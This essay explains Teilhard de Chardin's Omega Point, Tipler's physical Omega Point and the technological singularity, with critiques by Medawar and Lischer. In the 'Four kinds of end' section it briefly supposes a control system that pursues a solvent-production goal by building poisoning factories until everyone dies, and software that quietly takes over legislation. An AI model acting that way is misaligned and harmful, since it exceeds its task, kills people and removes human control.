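# The Omega Point and the technological singularity as an end of human civilisation

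## What do "Omega Point" and "singularity" mean, and what would count as an end?

The Omega Point and the technological singularity are two forecasts of where the growth of intelligence leads. The French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) used the name Omega Point for a final state of greatest complexity and consciousness toward which he believed the universe is moving. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, adopted the name in the 1980s for a theory about the last moments of a collapsing cosmos. The technological singularity is a predicted point, nearer in time, at which machines surpass human intelligence and people can no longer predict or govern the future. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the term in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he warned that soon after the creation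 of superhuman intelligence "the human era will be ended".

People describe both the Omega Point and the singularity as paradise and as doom, partly because the English word "end" can mean a purpose, a finishing point or a death. Teilhard meant something close to fulfilment by it, while a headline writer who announces the end of humanity means that everyone dies.

### Two Omega Points

Teilhard's Omega Point is the point outside time and space at which human minds, drawn together as far as they can be, unite with God while each remains a distinct person. Those minds make up what he called the noosphere, the layer of human thought and communication around the Earth. *The Formation of the Noosphere* derives the word from the Greek *noos*, mind, and describes the noosphere as "an envelope of thinking substance". The Dialogue Institute's *Teilhard* quotes him as saying that the layers of space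 and time "must somewhere ahead become involuted to a point which we might call Omega", after the last letter of the Greek alphabet. "Involuted" here means folded in on themselves.

Tipler's Omega Point is the point at which a finite universe collapses and time stops, after life has spread throughout the universe and has processed and stored unlimited information. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, Tipler (1989) acknowledged that he took the term from Teilhard and claimed that their ideas were also related. But the ideas differ greatly, because Teilhard was writing about human persons, whereas Tipler defined a living being as any entity that encodes information which natural selection preserves. A silicon machine can therefore count as alive, and Tipler's definition doesn't require any humans to be present at the end.

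### Three meanings of "singularity"

In physics, a singularity is where quantities such as density become infinite and the equations stop giving usable answers, as at the centre of a black hole. No light escapes from inside the black hole's boundary, called the event horizon, so nobody outside can see what happens inside. Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traced the technological sense of "singularity" to this picture.

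Tipler and Vinge use "singularity" in different senses, which can mislead anyone who reads them together. Tipler's Omega Point is a singularity in the literal, physical sense. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (Tipler, 2007) defines it as a final singularity without event horizons, so that every part of the universe stays in contact with every other part until the end. Vinge uses the word as a metaphor that depends on the idea of a horizon.

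People who use the metaphor mean different things by it. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted their views into three schools and identified a modest claim and a bold one in each.

Accelerating change is the thesis that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the next thirty years will bring more change than the last thirty. Its bold form holds that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky listed the inventor Ray Kurzweil among the thesis's advocates.

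Vinge's horizon thesis is that human brains have produced all technology and social progress so far, and that once something smarter does the work, the results will differ in kind from anything people have known. Yudkowsky illustrated the bold form of the thesis with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In his example, you would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, and by the same reasoning nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do. The example is weaker than it looks, because a spectator who cannot guess a single move can still say with some confidence who will win.

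An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which machines design better machines, each step speeding the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in a passage that Vinge quotes. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the outcome depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. With *k* at 0.9, one initial improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the total never passes ten. With *k* at 1.1, the fiftieth round alone adds roughly 117 improvements, and growth continues until *k* falls or the machines reach physical limits. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides the feedback into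 separate loops for software, chip technology and chip production. It predicts that automation will reach software first and chip production last. Software also has the shortest delays, because improving it requires training new models, while expanding chip production requires building factories.

These claims support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their bold ones. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extending it to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, means predicting what Vinge held to be unpredictable and assuming a steady pace where Good's feedback would bring a leap. Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three into "Singularity paste". Eden was more relaxed about combining them, since he found acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together in every careful account and treated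 them as parts of a single idea.

Yudkowsky's separation is more useful for judging whether the human world ends. Smooth acceleration need not end anything. An intelligence explosion might even happen under human direction, and Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Human foresight necessarily fails only under the horizon thesis.

### The vocabulary of last things

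Eschatology is a doctrine or theory about the last things, such as the end of the world and what follows it. The *eschaton* in Tipler's title is the final event. Physical eschatology uses physics to study the far future of the universe and of life in it. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) recounts a typical dispute in that field. The physicist Freeman Dyson had proposed a way for life to continue for ever, and in 2000 Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman replied that no finite system can perform infinitely many computations with finite energy.

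The Greek *apokalypsis* meant an unveiling, though "apocalypse" now suggests ruin. The last book of the New Testament, the Revelation or Apocalypse of John, is named for the things it discloses. Teilhard de Chardin's hope was apocalyptic in this older sense. In his 1952 essay *The End of the Species*, he looked to the summit of time for revelation as well as escape. Vinge described nearly the reverse, a future hidden from view, and wrote of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future".

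A millennium here means a golden age on Earth before the end. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in Revelation, and secular versions keep the peace and plenty without Christ's rule. Teilhard complained that believers in progress had reduced their hopes to a "threadbare millennium" of euphoria and abundance, and he thought people were right to lose heart at such a "bourgeois" paradise. *From Earth to Heaven* interprets him as expecting something like a secular millennium, but only as a stage before humanity leaves the Earth.

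### Four kinds of end

Writers on both subjects use "the end" for at least four different outcomes.

Extinction is an end that leaves neither humans nor successors that humans would value. Suppose a company tells a control system to make as much of an industrial solvent as it can. The system learns to build its own factories, which poison the air, and within a year everyone is dead. The pumps run for another decade until their bearings wear out, but nothing left on the planet is aware of them.

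In replacement, humans disappear but machines or other descendants carry on. For example, people might have fewer children in each generation, without famine or coercion, until the last woman dies in a hospital where machines do the nursing. The machines would hold a funeral and continue to practise astronomy, law and music. Tipler forecast replacement in the long run. He called intelligent machines our "mind children" and wrote that in the far future our descendants "won't be Homo sapiens".

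Transformation is an end in which people survive by becoming something no longer human in the present sense. Suppose a man of seventy replaces a failing part of his brain with an electronic one and likes the result. By 150 he has no original tissue left. By 300 he has pooled his memories with those of forty friends and cannot tell which childhood was his, although no one has died. Teilhard's rebirth outside time and space is an end of this kind, and so is the best case Vinge could imagine, in which humans "would become their own successors".

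Loss of control leaves humans alive but no longer deciding what happens. For example, a country could have regular elections, excellent hospitals and a parliament that debates every bill, while software drafts all the bills and the speeches for and against them. Parliament would never have debated a motion to switch the software off. Vinge imagined something similar for people who stay as they are while others enhance themselves. They would be treated kindly, perhaps with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves".

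These outcomes are not sharply separated. A planet of busy machines counts as replacement rather than extinction only if humans would have found something to value in those machines. When the change is gradual, replacement is hard to distinguish from transformation, because someone has to judge whether the later being is still the earlier one. Vinge questioned how much fellow-feeling a mind that had grown enough to live indefinitely could have with the soul it started as. Tipler cited Darwin's remark that no existing species will pass its likeness unaltered to the distant future. By that standard, humanity will come to some kind of end with or without computers. The singularity is unusual because its forecasters expect it within decades.

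### One future as utopia and as end

An emulation is a computer simulation exact enough to reproduce a mind or a world. *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007) uses "emulated" to mean "simulated exactly". Suppose that no living humans remain, but engineers have emulated all ten billion members of the last generation to have bodies. The emulations live in simulated towns, work when they like, fall in love, never fall ill, and say they are content when asked.

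If an exact copy of your mind is you, the copying rescued everyone from disease and death, and this is a happy transformation. If the copy is somebody else who remembers your life, then ten billion people died and contented strangers replaced them, which is replacement. If emulations have no experiences at all, it is extinction. The observable facts are the same in all three cases. Which one applies depends on what makes someone the same person over time and on what it takes to be conscious, and better forecasting will not settle either question. Tipler's 1989 definition of a person, as a computer program that can pass the Turing test (roughly, converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a human), would make the emulations people, but would not by itself make them the same people who were copied.

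Vinge also ended his essay with two views of one future, in which minds can merge, copy themselves and live without limit. He wrote that from one angle this "fits many of our happiest dreams" and from another it resembles his worst case. Eden instead attributed the split to confusion between two forecasts that share a name, an often dystopian one about artificial minds and a usually utopian one about humans who enhance themselves. That explains only part of the disagreement, since two people may agree on every detail of the emulation world and still disagree about whether it is a catastrophe.

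Anyone who describes such a future to the public has to choose what to put first. A utopian frame presents the transition as deliverance from scarcity, disease or death, while a catastrophic frame presents it as the destruction or dispossession of humanity. The emulation world could be described in either frame, because nobody there ever falls ill and no human being is left alive.

A framing effect is a change in opinion caused by how someone presents a matter. Suppose one surgeon tells patients that 90 in 100 people survive an operation, and another tells patients that 10 in 100 die. If fewer of the second surgeon's patients agree to the same operation, and nothing else differs between the groups, the wording caused the difference. Researchers usually test for the effect by randomly assigning people to different versions and comparing their answers. Stories about AI are hard to test this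 way because hopeful and frightening stories tend to differ in their facts as well as their tone, such as who survives, so a reader who changes her mind may be responding to the facts.

### Landmarks

- 1955: Teilhard's main account of his Omega Point appears in French, according to EBSCO's *The Phenomenon of Man by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*.
- 1958: The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalls in print a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history.
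- 1965: Good publishes his argument for an intelligence explosion.
- 1989: Tipler presents his Omega Point theory to readers of *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science.
- 1993: Vinge delivers his essay on the technological singularity to a symposium with NASA sponsorship.
- 1998: Astronomers discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which *The Beginning and the End* counts against Tipler's Omega Point.

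## How did Teilhard de Chardin think the human world would end?

Teilhard expected human minds to keep growing together, perhaps for several million more years, until they became so concentrated that they broke away from their bodies and the Earth and joined God, while the planet died. He gave his fullest account in a book written in Peking between June 1938 and June 1940. The Church never let him publish it, and in 1950 Rome refused even a revised version. He left his manuscripts to a friend, who could publish them after his death because a Jesuit needed permission to publish only while he was alive.

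In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard de Chardin (1955) asked readers to take the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", so it is fair to judge it as one. The last chapter presents the end of the world as the conclusion of an argument that starts with atoms.

### From atoms to thought

Consciousness is obvious in humans but undetectable in a stone, and many scientists of Teilhard de Chardin's day treated it as an oddity that physics could ignore. Teilhard compared this to dismissing radium as an abnormal substance, when its behaviour had revealed a property of matter in general. He concluded by analogy that everything has an inside as well as an outside, which he called the "within" and the "without", and that in simple matter the within is too faint to notice.

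Teilhard de Chardin's law of complexity and consciousness holds that the better organised a body is, the more developed its consciousness. In his 1945 lecture *Life and the Planets*, he measured complexity by the number of a thing's elements and how tightly they are linked. By this measure, a haemoglobin molecule, with a molecular weight of 68,000, ranks above an atom, and a duckweed plant, with roughly 4 × 10²⁰ atoms, ranks far above any molecule. He left stars off the scale because he considered them mere aggregates, however large. Teilhard noticed that the order of complexity was also the order in which these things had appeared in the history of the universe. He therefore took the scale to show the direction in which the universe was developing, with living planets far ahead of the galaxies.

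Teilhard needed a theory of energy to explain this movement. He observed that we must eat to think, but that the same slice of bread can fuel any thought, so there is no fixed rate of conversion between physical and mental effort. He proposed that all energy is fundamentally psychic and has two components. Tangential energy links a particle to others at its own level of complexity, and is roughly what physicists measure. Radial energy draws the particle towards greater complexity. When a particle with spare tangential energy combines with its neighbours, the result is more complex and has more radial energy, which brings about a further arrangement.

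Teilhard saw that the total energy of the universe increases under this scheme, which contradicts the conservation of energy. He replied that the increase becomes appreciable only in very complex things, such as human beings and their societies, but he offered no measurement. The distinction between the two energies matters for the end of the world because free tangential energy runs down, as thermodynamics requires, while radial energy can, in his view, escape the decline.

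Gradual progress along the scale can lead to a sudden change of state, just as water heats steadily and then boils, or slices through a cone shrink until the last one is a point. Teilhard thought such a change occurred in an ape-like ancestor when its consciousness turned back on itself. He wrote that an animal knows, but a human being knows that he knows. He called this change the threshold of reflection and held that life crossed it in a single step, between one individual and another, although an onlooker would have seen almost nothing. He later used this threshold as the model for his account of the end of the world.

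### Pressure on a round Earth

Teilhard de Chardin argued that humans could have kept spreading forever on an endless plain, but because the Earth is a globe, they filled the available space and then had to pack in more tightly. Railways, aircraft and radio increased this pressure further by widening each person's reach. He compared human history to the meridians, which spread out from one pole and meet at the other. Human populations had diverged without splitting into separate species, and he took this as a sign that they were already converging.

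Teilhard thought machines had a part in the process. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* he counted radio, television and electronic computers among the organs of a collective brain. The philosopher Eric Steinhart has since credited him with foreseeing the singularity. Teilhard even found mass unemployment encouraging, because he argued that automatic machinery frees people for research, just as automatic digestion frees a theorist to reason. He called putting the unemployed back to work on the machines a "biological absurdity".

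Pressure might simply crush people. Teilhard had watched the mass movements of the 1930s produce "the crystal instead of the cell; the ant-hill instead of brotherhood". He answered that union differentiates, a rule he applied to everything from cells to souls. The cells of a body specialise as they combine, and lovers become more themselves through each other. He thought humanity could unite in the same way if people met "centre to centre", through affection, and not merely through a common task or master.

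Teilhard himself raised the objection that nobody can love more than a few people. He replied that the longing people feel before nature or music shows a capacity to love the whole. Even if it does, that longing is private, and it is hard to see how it would hold several billion strangers together. In *From Earth to Heaven* (1975), the theologian Richard Lischer also doubted that the round Earth would unite people by crowding them together. He called the idea "more a poetic conceit than a serious scientific explanation", since crowding can drive people apart as easily as it unites them. He suggested that people who live in tower blocks cluster together partly to escape one another.

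### Why Omega must already exist

Teilhard de Chardin thought it would be a waste if the final state were only a very united humanity, with nothing above it. Followers of Marx hoped that people's ideas, discoveries and works of art would live on in humanity's common stock, but to him these were only the shadow of the person who had made them. A person cannot pass himself on like a torch, he wrote, because "we are the very flame of that torch". He thought a union worth reaching would have to keep the persons themselves, and that they would need a centre distinct from all of them, which he called Omega, to hold them together.

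Teilhard gave two reasons why Omega could not be something that humans will one day produce. First, nobody can love an abstraction or someone who doesn't exist yet, so a centre that draws people together through love must be personal and already present. Second, anything that depends on the Earth will perish with it, and humans can foresee this. He believed that humanity would eventually "go on strike" if it thought its labour led to nothing. He concluded that Omega must stand outside the process it completes.

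Omega is therefore already at work. Teilhard held that when an animal dies, its radial energy sinks back into tangential energy, but when a human dies, the radial energy breaks free and returns to Omega. Souls have been leaving this way one at a time since the first human deaths, and at the end of the world all those remaining would leave together.

Both reasons depend on inferring what is real from what human action needs. Teilhard was open about this, and wrote that the best guarantee that a thing will happen is that it seems to us "vitally necessary". But needing something does not make it real. The strike is a prediction about psychology, and a doubtful one, since plenty of people work hard at things they expect to perish. Even if people did stop working, that would show only that despair is harmful.

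Teilhard admitted that comets, earthquakes, microbes, war or sterility could strike humanity, but he was sure that none would end it early. He argued that thought had appeared on Earth only once, that no other branch of life could replace it, and that a universe that aborted it would be absurd. He also believed that planets were rare, and in his 1945 lecture he repeated the astronomer James Jeans's estimate that perhaps one star in 100,000 has any. Astronomers have since found that planets are common, so thought might exist elsewhere and continue after humanity ends.

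Teilhard was more careful in a postscript that he added about ten years after finishing the book. He wrote that final success was not "necessary, inevitable and certain", because chance and human freedom could each spoil it. He expected the number of people to reduce the risk, since errors matter less in a large population. He mentioned a positive guarantee only in a footnote, where he wrote that a Christian finds one in the incarnation of God, but that this went beyond his method. The footnote suggests that his earlier confidence had come from this belief.

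### "The Ultimate"

The last chapter closes with six pages called "The Ultimate". Teilhard de Chardin began by arguing that the way out had to be psychical, not an escape into space. Life might one day invade other planets or make mental contact with another noosphere, but he thought both too improbable to dwell on. In his view, the human body is too closely adapted to the Earth, and cosmic time is so long that two thinking planets are unlikely to reach comparable stages at the same time.

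Teilhard thought the human world would end when humanity crossed a second threshold of reflection. The first human had crossed the first threshold when its mind turned back on itself, which produced a self. Once enough minds had drawn together closely enough, he thought, humanity as a whole would turn back on itself in the same way, at a single point. In doing so, it would give up its foothold on the planet and shift its centre to Omega.

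Teilhard described the event in three short paragraphs, each opening with the words "The end of the world". In the first, the noosphere folds inwards, having become as complex and centred as it can be. In the second, a balance tips and mind detaches from its "material matrix" to rest its full weight on "God-Omega". The third describes a critical point of "maturation and escape". In this account, matter continues to exist but mind no longer depends on it.

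Teilhard then described two possible states of the Earth as that moment approached, which he called almost contradictory. In the first, science has conquered disease and hunger, hatred has died away, and the final convergence takes place in peace. He said this outcome agreed best with his theory and that people should work towards it as an ideal.

Teilhard added a footnote to keep readers from taking the passage as a description of the old dream of an earthly paradise at the end of time, with which he said this peace had nothing in common. It would also be a state of extreme tension, because a critical point was near. People who reach a golden age intend to stay there, but Teilhard's last generation, though healthy and well fed, would be under more strain than any before it.

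In Teilhard's other answer, evil grows alongside good and peaks at the end in some new form. Some people seek completion in humanity itself, and others in something greater. The noosphere splits in two as it reaches its point of unity, and only those who accept Omega cross over to it. At that moment the planet is exhausted, minds are most divided and the pull of Omega is strongest. Teilhard noted that this version was closer to traditional apocalyptic teaching, but he did not choose between the two. In either case, he wrote, the end would be an "ecstasy" caused by an excess of inner tension.

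Teilhard left open which of the two endings would happen. Everyone alive reaches Omega in the peaceful one, but only some people do in the other. He did not estimate how many, or say what happens to those who refuse.

### The same ending in 1924, 1945 and 1952

Teilhard de Chardin (1924) had been less reticent in *The End of the World*, written fourteen years before he began the book. He imagined a mature humanity in which each person must give God a final yes or no. Those who want still greater mastery of the world separate from those who long for its death so that God can absorb them. Christ then returns, in the Parousia, like a flash of lightning. Some people enter an eternal communion, and the others undergo "the conscious agonies of an interminable decomposition". The whole cosmos ends, not only the Earth. Teilhard pictured what remains as a calm ocean in which each drop is still conscious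 of being itself.

Teilhard finished this essay in March 1924 and, according to the biologist Julian Huxley, coined the word "noosphere" in 1925. He had therefore already described the crush of massed minds, the schism, the inward escape and the union that preserves each self before he had much of the biological vocabulary he later used to present them.

Teilhard de Chardin used less religious imagery over time. In March 1945, he told an audience at the French embassy in Peking that humanity might detach itself from the planet and leave the Earth and stars to sink back into a dwindling mass of energy. He conceded that this might look like death from the outside. He also dismissed the idea of moving to Venus, asking why nobody had already invaded the Earth if such journeys were possible. The physicist Enrico Fermi made much the same question famous five years later.

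In *The End of the Species* (1952), Teilhard de Chardin addressed people who were gloomy about the prospect of extinction. Palaeontologists estimated that an average branch of the animal kingdom lasted tens of millions of years. Other writers offered the consolation that an intelligent species might last far longer than average, and that it could move elsewhere once it had used up the Earth. Teilhard found both ideas "intolerable" because they postponed the end without altering it. He also thought them scientifically false. In his view, a species that merely survived and spread out would run down, whereas humanity was drawing together.

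He was just as critical of those who promised comfort. As an example of the golden age he despised, he cited a French film of the time, *La Vie commence demain* ("Life begins tomorrow"). He argued that people need a hunger for "more-being" and that well-being will not sustain them. The essay mentions neither Christ nor the schism.

### What kind of end is it?

The end Teilhard described counts as a transformation only if he was right about Omega. If so, the people who reach Omega survive as themselves, though without bodies or a planet. It isn't replacement, because no machines or descendants take over from them. It also isn't loss of control, because in the 1924 essay the outcome depends on a free decision.

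Without Omega, the same story would end in extinction, with an extraordinarily united species dying on an exhausted planet. The version with the split is harder to classify. Some people are transformed. The fate of the rest is unstated in the book, but in the 1924 essay it is unending torment, which none of the four kinds of end covers.

### The society before the end

In *From Earth to Heaven*, Lischer compared the organised society Teilhard expected before the departure with the one Marx predicted. Marx's free individual hunts in the morning and philosophises after dinner, Teilhard's man in the street does research in physics or biology, and both have forgotten the profit motive. Teilhard also expected a world language, the end of war, and a single morality and ideology. But he thought this society would fall apart "in self-disgust" if it had no God to unite with.

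Lischer's reading has two stages, a society that looks like a utopia and then a departure that abandons it, which helps to explain why critics have disagreed about whether Teilhard was a utopian. The reading fits Teilhard's peaceful ending better than his other one, in which humanity never agrees as a whole. Lischer knew of this split but treated it as one of Teilhard's rare biblical touches.

Lischer objected mainly to how Teilhard thought humanity would reach the Omega Point. Teilhard wanted an elite of "seers", drawn from every race, class and nation, to lead the way, and he described the mass of humanity as "profoundly inferior and repulsive". In essays collected as *Human Energy*, he argued that society should give priority to people with a capacity for development over "life's rejects", and he favoured some form of eugenics for ethnic groups he considered unprogressive. Lischer could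 not reconcile this with the gospel, or with Teilhard's own forecast of a humanity united by love.

*The Phenomenon of Man* has a milder version of the same idea. In it, Teilhard de Chardin called for "a nobly human form of eugenics", first for individuals and then for societies. He also condemned the hope that one race might rise over the death of the others as "false and against nature", a view in tension with his support for eugenics.

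His attitude to dictatorship was similarly divided. He deplored the restraints that communism and National Socialism imposed, but he described modern totalitarianism as the distortion of "something magnificent". In March 1945 he still said it was too early to judge the recent totalitarian experiments fairly. Lischer objected that only coercion makes everyone think alike, and warned that people who expect freedom to arrive at the end of a long natural process may learn to tolerate repression in the meantime. He granted that Teilhard never accepted violence as a means.

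Lischer's criticism can be extended. If the way out opens only when minds have become unanimous, anyone who disagrees delays everyone else's salvation. Teilhard meant people to agree freely, but he described no institution that would protect a dissenter, and in the second of his two endings the dissenters are the people who refuse God.

### Huxley, Medawar and Rome

Julian Huxley, the first director general of UNESCO, was a friend of Teilhard's but did not share his religion. His introduction to the English edition, written in December 1958, remains the best-known scientific defence of the book. Huxley had independently concluded that human culture continues biological evolution beyond a "critical point". He agreed that humanity was converging, and pointed out that birds have divided into about 8,500 species while human beings are still one species.

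Huxley still had large reservations. He thought that complexity was a precondition of mind but might not be its cause. He would have preferred to treat Omega as a new form of organisation beyond which nobody can yet see, rather than as a final state, so his defence of Teilhard keeps the idea of progress without the end of the world. He also could not fully accept Teilhard's attempt to reconcile the supernatural side of Christianity with evolution.

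The immunologist and Nobel laureate Peter Medawar reviewed Teilhard's book *The Phenomenon of Man* in 1961, in a hostile essay of the same title. He wrote of Teilhard that "before deceiving others he has taken great pains to deceive himself". Medawar argued that Teilhard used words such as energy, tension, force and dimension as metaphors while relying on the authority they carry in physics. The book describes consciousness as a kind of energy, then as a dimension, then as something made of particles.

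Medawar also denied that evolution has a main line leading to humanity. Teilhard had identified one by following the growth of brains, so he left out plants and said little that was clear about insects. Medawar suggested that if Teilhard's "radial energy" meant anything, it meant information. A fertilised human egg contains richer genetic instructions than a bacterium does. Engineers can measure information fairly precisely, but this does not measure how conscious something is.

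Parts of the review are unfair. Medawar looked down on palaeontology as an undemanding science, and he declined to criticise the central argument because he thought that stating it was enough to expose it. He did not discuss the two possible endings. His points about energy and the main line of evolution are sound, though, and Teilhard had already admitted the difficulty about conservation. Huxley does little to defend Teilhard's account of the end of the world against these points, because he too rejected the step from evolution to a supernatural Omega. Medawar remarked that the reconciliation with Christianity that Huxley could not accept is "just what Teilhard's book is about".

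The Church objected to Teilhard's ideas on doctrinal grounds. In the 1920s his superiors stopped him from teaching because of his ideas about original sin. On 30 June 1962, seven years after his death, the Holy Office, the Vatican's doctrinal department, warned that his works contained ambiguities and serious errors that offended Catholic teaching. It urged bishops, seminary rectors and university heads to protect the young from them, but expressly declined to judge the natural science. In 1981 the Vatican said the warning still applied.

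Later popes were friendlier to Teilhard. Benedict XVI spoke in 2009 of his "great vision" of a cosmos that becomes a living offering to God. Francis cited him in the 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, in a passage about the final destiny of the universe. Both popes approved of his account of last things but did not address his theory of energy.

### Biology or theology?

Some of Teilhard's argument is ordinary science, or close to it. Animals with elaborate nervous systems do seem to have richer mental lives, and human societies have become more closely connected. The claim that every particle has a faint inner life is a philosophical position that some philosophers still defend, though nobody knows how to test it. The claim that convergence must reach an endpoint is weaker. "Every cone has an apex," Teilhard wrote in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, but a trend in human history can level off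 or reverse, and nothing in biology requires it to continue to a final point.

The departure from the Earth is the hardest step to defend, because it contradicts his own law of complexity. Teilhard de Chardin defined consciousness, for scientific purposes, as "the specific effect of organised complexity", but a mind that has left its material matrix has no organised matter to produce it. He noticed the difficulty, and wrote in *The Formation of the Noosphere* that at the summit the compass "runs amok", because humanity has nothing further to combine with and the law ceases to operate. He then appealed to the will to survive, which led him to what he called "the problem of God". In a note to the essay, his fellow Jesuit Pierre Charles assured readers that in Teilhard's thinking "biology merges into theology".

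Teilhard de Chardin presented *The Phenomenon of Man* as a scientific treatise, but he acknowledged in it that his argument relied on faith. He wrote that there was no tangible evidence either for an absurd universe or for one open to human hopes, and that hope had only "rational invitations to an act of faith" to support it. In the epilogue he doubted that he would have proposed Omega as a rational hypothesis if he had not already found it, as a believer, in Christianity. A few pages later he presented the existence of Christianity, with its power to inspire universal love, as a crosscheck on the theory, but this check is not independent because Christianity had supplied the model for Omega.

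## Does Tipler's Omega Point hold up as physics?

Tipler tried to derive from physics an idea that Teilhard had taken partly on faith, that thought never stops. He described a kind of collapsing universe that would last a finite time but have room for infinitely many thoughts. The mathematics behind this claim is sound given its assumptions, but almost all of the thinking would have to happen under conditions that no tested theory covers. Several of Tipler's predictions also failed, and astronomers don't know whether the universe will collapse.

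### Dyson's cold universe

Physicists used to avoid writing about the far future, and the physicist Freeman Dyson found only a handful of papers on it, written "in an apologetic or jocular style". In *Time without end* (1979), he asked whether life could last forever in an open universe, which is infinite and never stops expanding. The difficulty is that such a universe keeps cooling and its sources of energy run down.

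Dyson's answer assumed that consciousness needs only the right structure, so life could move into some other material, perhaps a cloud of charged dust grains, and run colder. If consciousness needs flesh and blood, it will end when the last warm places do. Dyson proposed that a copy of a creature, built to work at half the temperature, would live at half the speed and notice no difference. It would have half as many thoughts per hour on a quarter of the power, so each thought would use half as much energy.

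Cooling alone isn't enough, because a very cold body cannot radiate its waste heat fast enough. Dyson therefore proposed that life hibernate, thinking in bursts but radiating heat continuously. In his worked example, experienced time grows as the fourth root of clock time, so when the universe is 10,000 times older, its inhabitants have had ten times as much experience. Experienced time grows without limit, yet a society as complex as present-day humanity could run forever on about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours.

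Dyson had much less hope for a closed universe. Such a universe has a finite volume but no edge, much as the surface of a ball has a finite area but no edge. In the simplest models, its own gravity eventually stops the expansion and pulls everything back together in a "big crunch". Radiation grows hotter as the universe contracts, and Dyson expected it to kill everyone.

Dyson considered whether life could fit infinitely many thoughts into the time before the crunch by thinking faster as the temperature rose. If τ is the time left, the temperature of the background radiation grows as 1/τ^(2/3), and under Dyson's rule the speed of thought grows with it. This growth is too slow. From one second before the end, life would have only three times as many thoughts as it would at a constant speed. Dyson also found that even this finite experience would need an infinite supply of energy.

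Tipler took up the case Dyson had dismissed, a closed universe. In an interview with the science writer John Horgan (2024), *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, he said Dyson's paper had made him wonder whether life could survive forever in such a universe.

### A universe without horizons

If two friends live in distant galaxies while a closed universe collapses, there comes a moment after which nothing that happens to one can affect the other, because even light would not arrive before the end. An observer's event horizon is the boundary between the events he can still learn about before the end and those he can't. In an ordinary collapse the horizons close in on everyone, until eventually one side of a brain can no longer signal to the other.

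The mathematician Roger Penrose devised a way to describe the end of time using this kind of contact. Each object that lasts until the end has a set of events from which a signal could have reached it. Two objects arrive at the same point of what Penrose called the c-boundary ("c" stands for "causal") if and only if their sets are identical. An ordinary closed universe ends in a three-dimensional sphere of such points, because the objects in it end out of contact with one another. If there are no event horizons, every set contains the whole history of the universe, and the c-boundary shrinks to a single point, which is Tipler's Omega Point.

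In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler (1994) sets three conditions besides contact for life to last forever. At least one history of information processing has to run all the way to the c-boundary, the amount of information processed within its reach has to be infinite, and the amount stored has to grow without limit. Storage has to grow because a mind with a finite memory has only finitely many possible states, so it would eventually start repeating itself, and Tipler did not count endless repetition as eternal life.

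Tipler concluded that life must spread through the entire universe. If it stayed in one region, horizons would form around it and trap it in a space shrinking faster than the universe as a whole. He thought there would be enough time, because he expected the universe to keep expanding for about 10¹⁸ years. In his model, light that set out at the Big Bang reaches the far side of the universe just as the expansion stops. Life travelling at nearly the speed of light could therefore fill the universe soon after the collapse began.

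### Steering the collapse

Dyson had found that life in a collapsing universe would need infinite energy. Tipler proposed getting that energy from the collapse itself. A closed universe rarely shrinks evenly. In one special case, named after the mathematician Abraham Taub, it shrinks in one direction while staying about the same size in the other two, like a ball being squashed flat. Radiation travelling in the shrinking direction becomes hotter than radiation travelling in the other two. An engine can run on this temperature difference, which grows without limit as the universe flattens.

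Uneven collapse could also remove the horizons. When the universe becomes short enough in one direction, light can travel round it. Tipler calculated that a single circuit requires the universe to shrink by a factor of about 70 in that direction while the other two stay the same size. The universe then has to become rounder and flatten in the second direction, then in the third, and repeat the cycle infinitely many times. The physicist Charles Misner had invented this sequence to describe the beginning of the universe, but dropped it when he realised how improbable it was.

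Tipler thought that intelligent life could guide the universe through an improbable sequence of flattenings by exploiting the chaos in the equations for a collapsing universe, where a small push at the right moment can have an enormous effect later. He never explained what the pushes would be. They would also have to begin in every part of the universe according to a single plan, before light could circle the universe even once to coordinate them.

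A universe without horizons is at least mathematically possible. In *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, Tipler and four co-authors gave a simple example in which the radius shrinks in direct proportion to the time left, so light circles the universe infinitely many times before the end. But the example relies on matter with negative pressure, and Tipler had called such models unphysical in his book. It doesn't establish whether a real universe could collapse this way.

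### Infinite thought in finite time

It sounds impossible to have infinitely many thoughts before a fixed deadline. Thermodynamics allows it, provided that there is enough power. Irreversibly storing a bit of information at temperature *T* costs at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, a fixed number that converts temperature into energy. If life has power *P* at its disposal, the number of bits *N* it can process before the end therefore satisfies

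*N* ≤ ∫ *P* / (*kT* ln 2) d*t*.

Whether the total is finite depends on how fast the ratio *P*/*T* grows as the time left, τ, runs out. If it grows as 1/τ^(2/3), as Dyson's rule gives, the total is finite. If it grows as 1/τ, the total is proportional to the logarithm of 1/τ, which grows without bound as τ approaches zero. Tipler needs the energy from the uneven collapse to reach this faster rate.

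Suppose one second remains and life spends half the remaining time on each step of a calculation. The first step takes half a second, the second takes a quarter, and there is always time for another. About a millisecond is left after ten steps, and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ seconds after 100. The 144th step leaves less than the Planck time, roughly 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the scale at which known physics stops applying.

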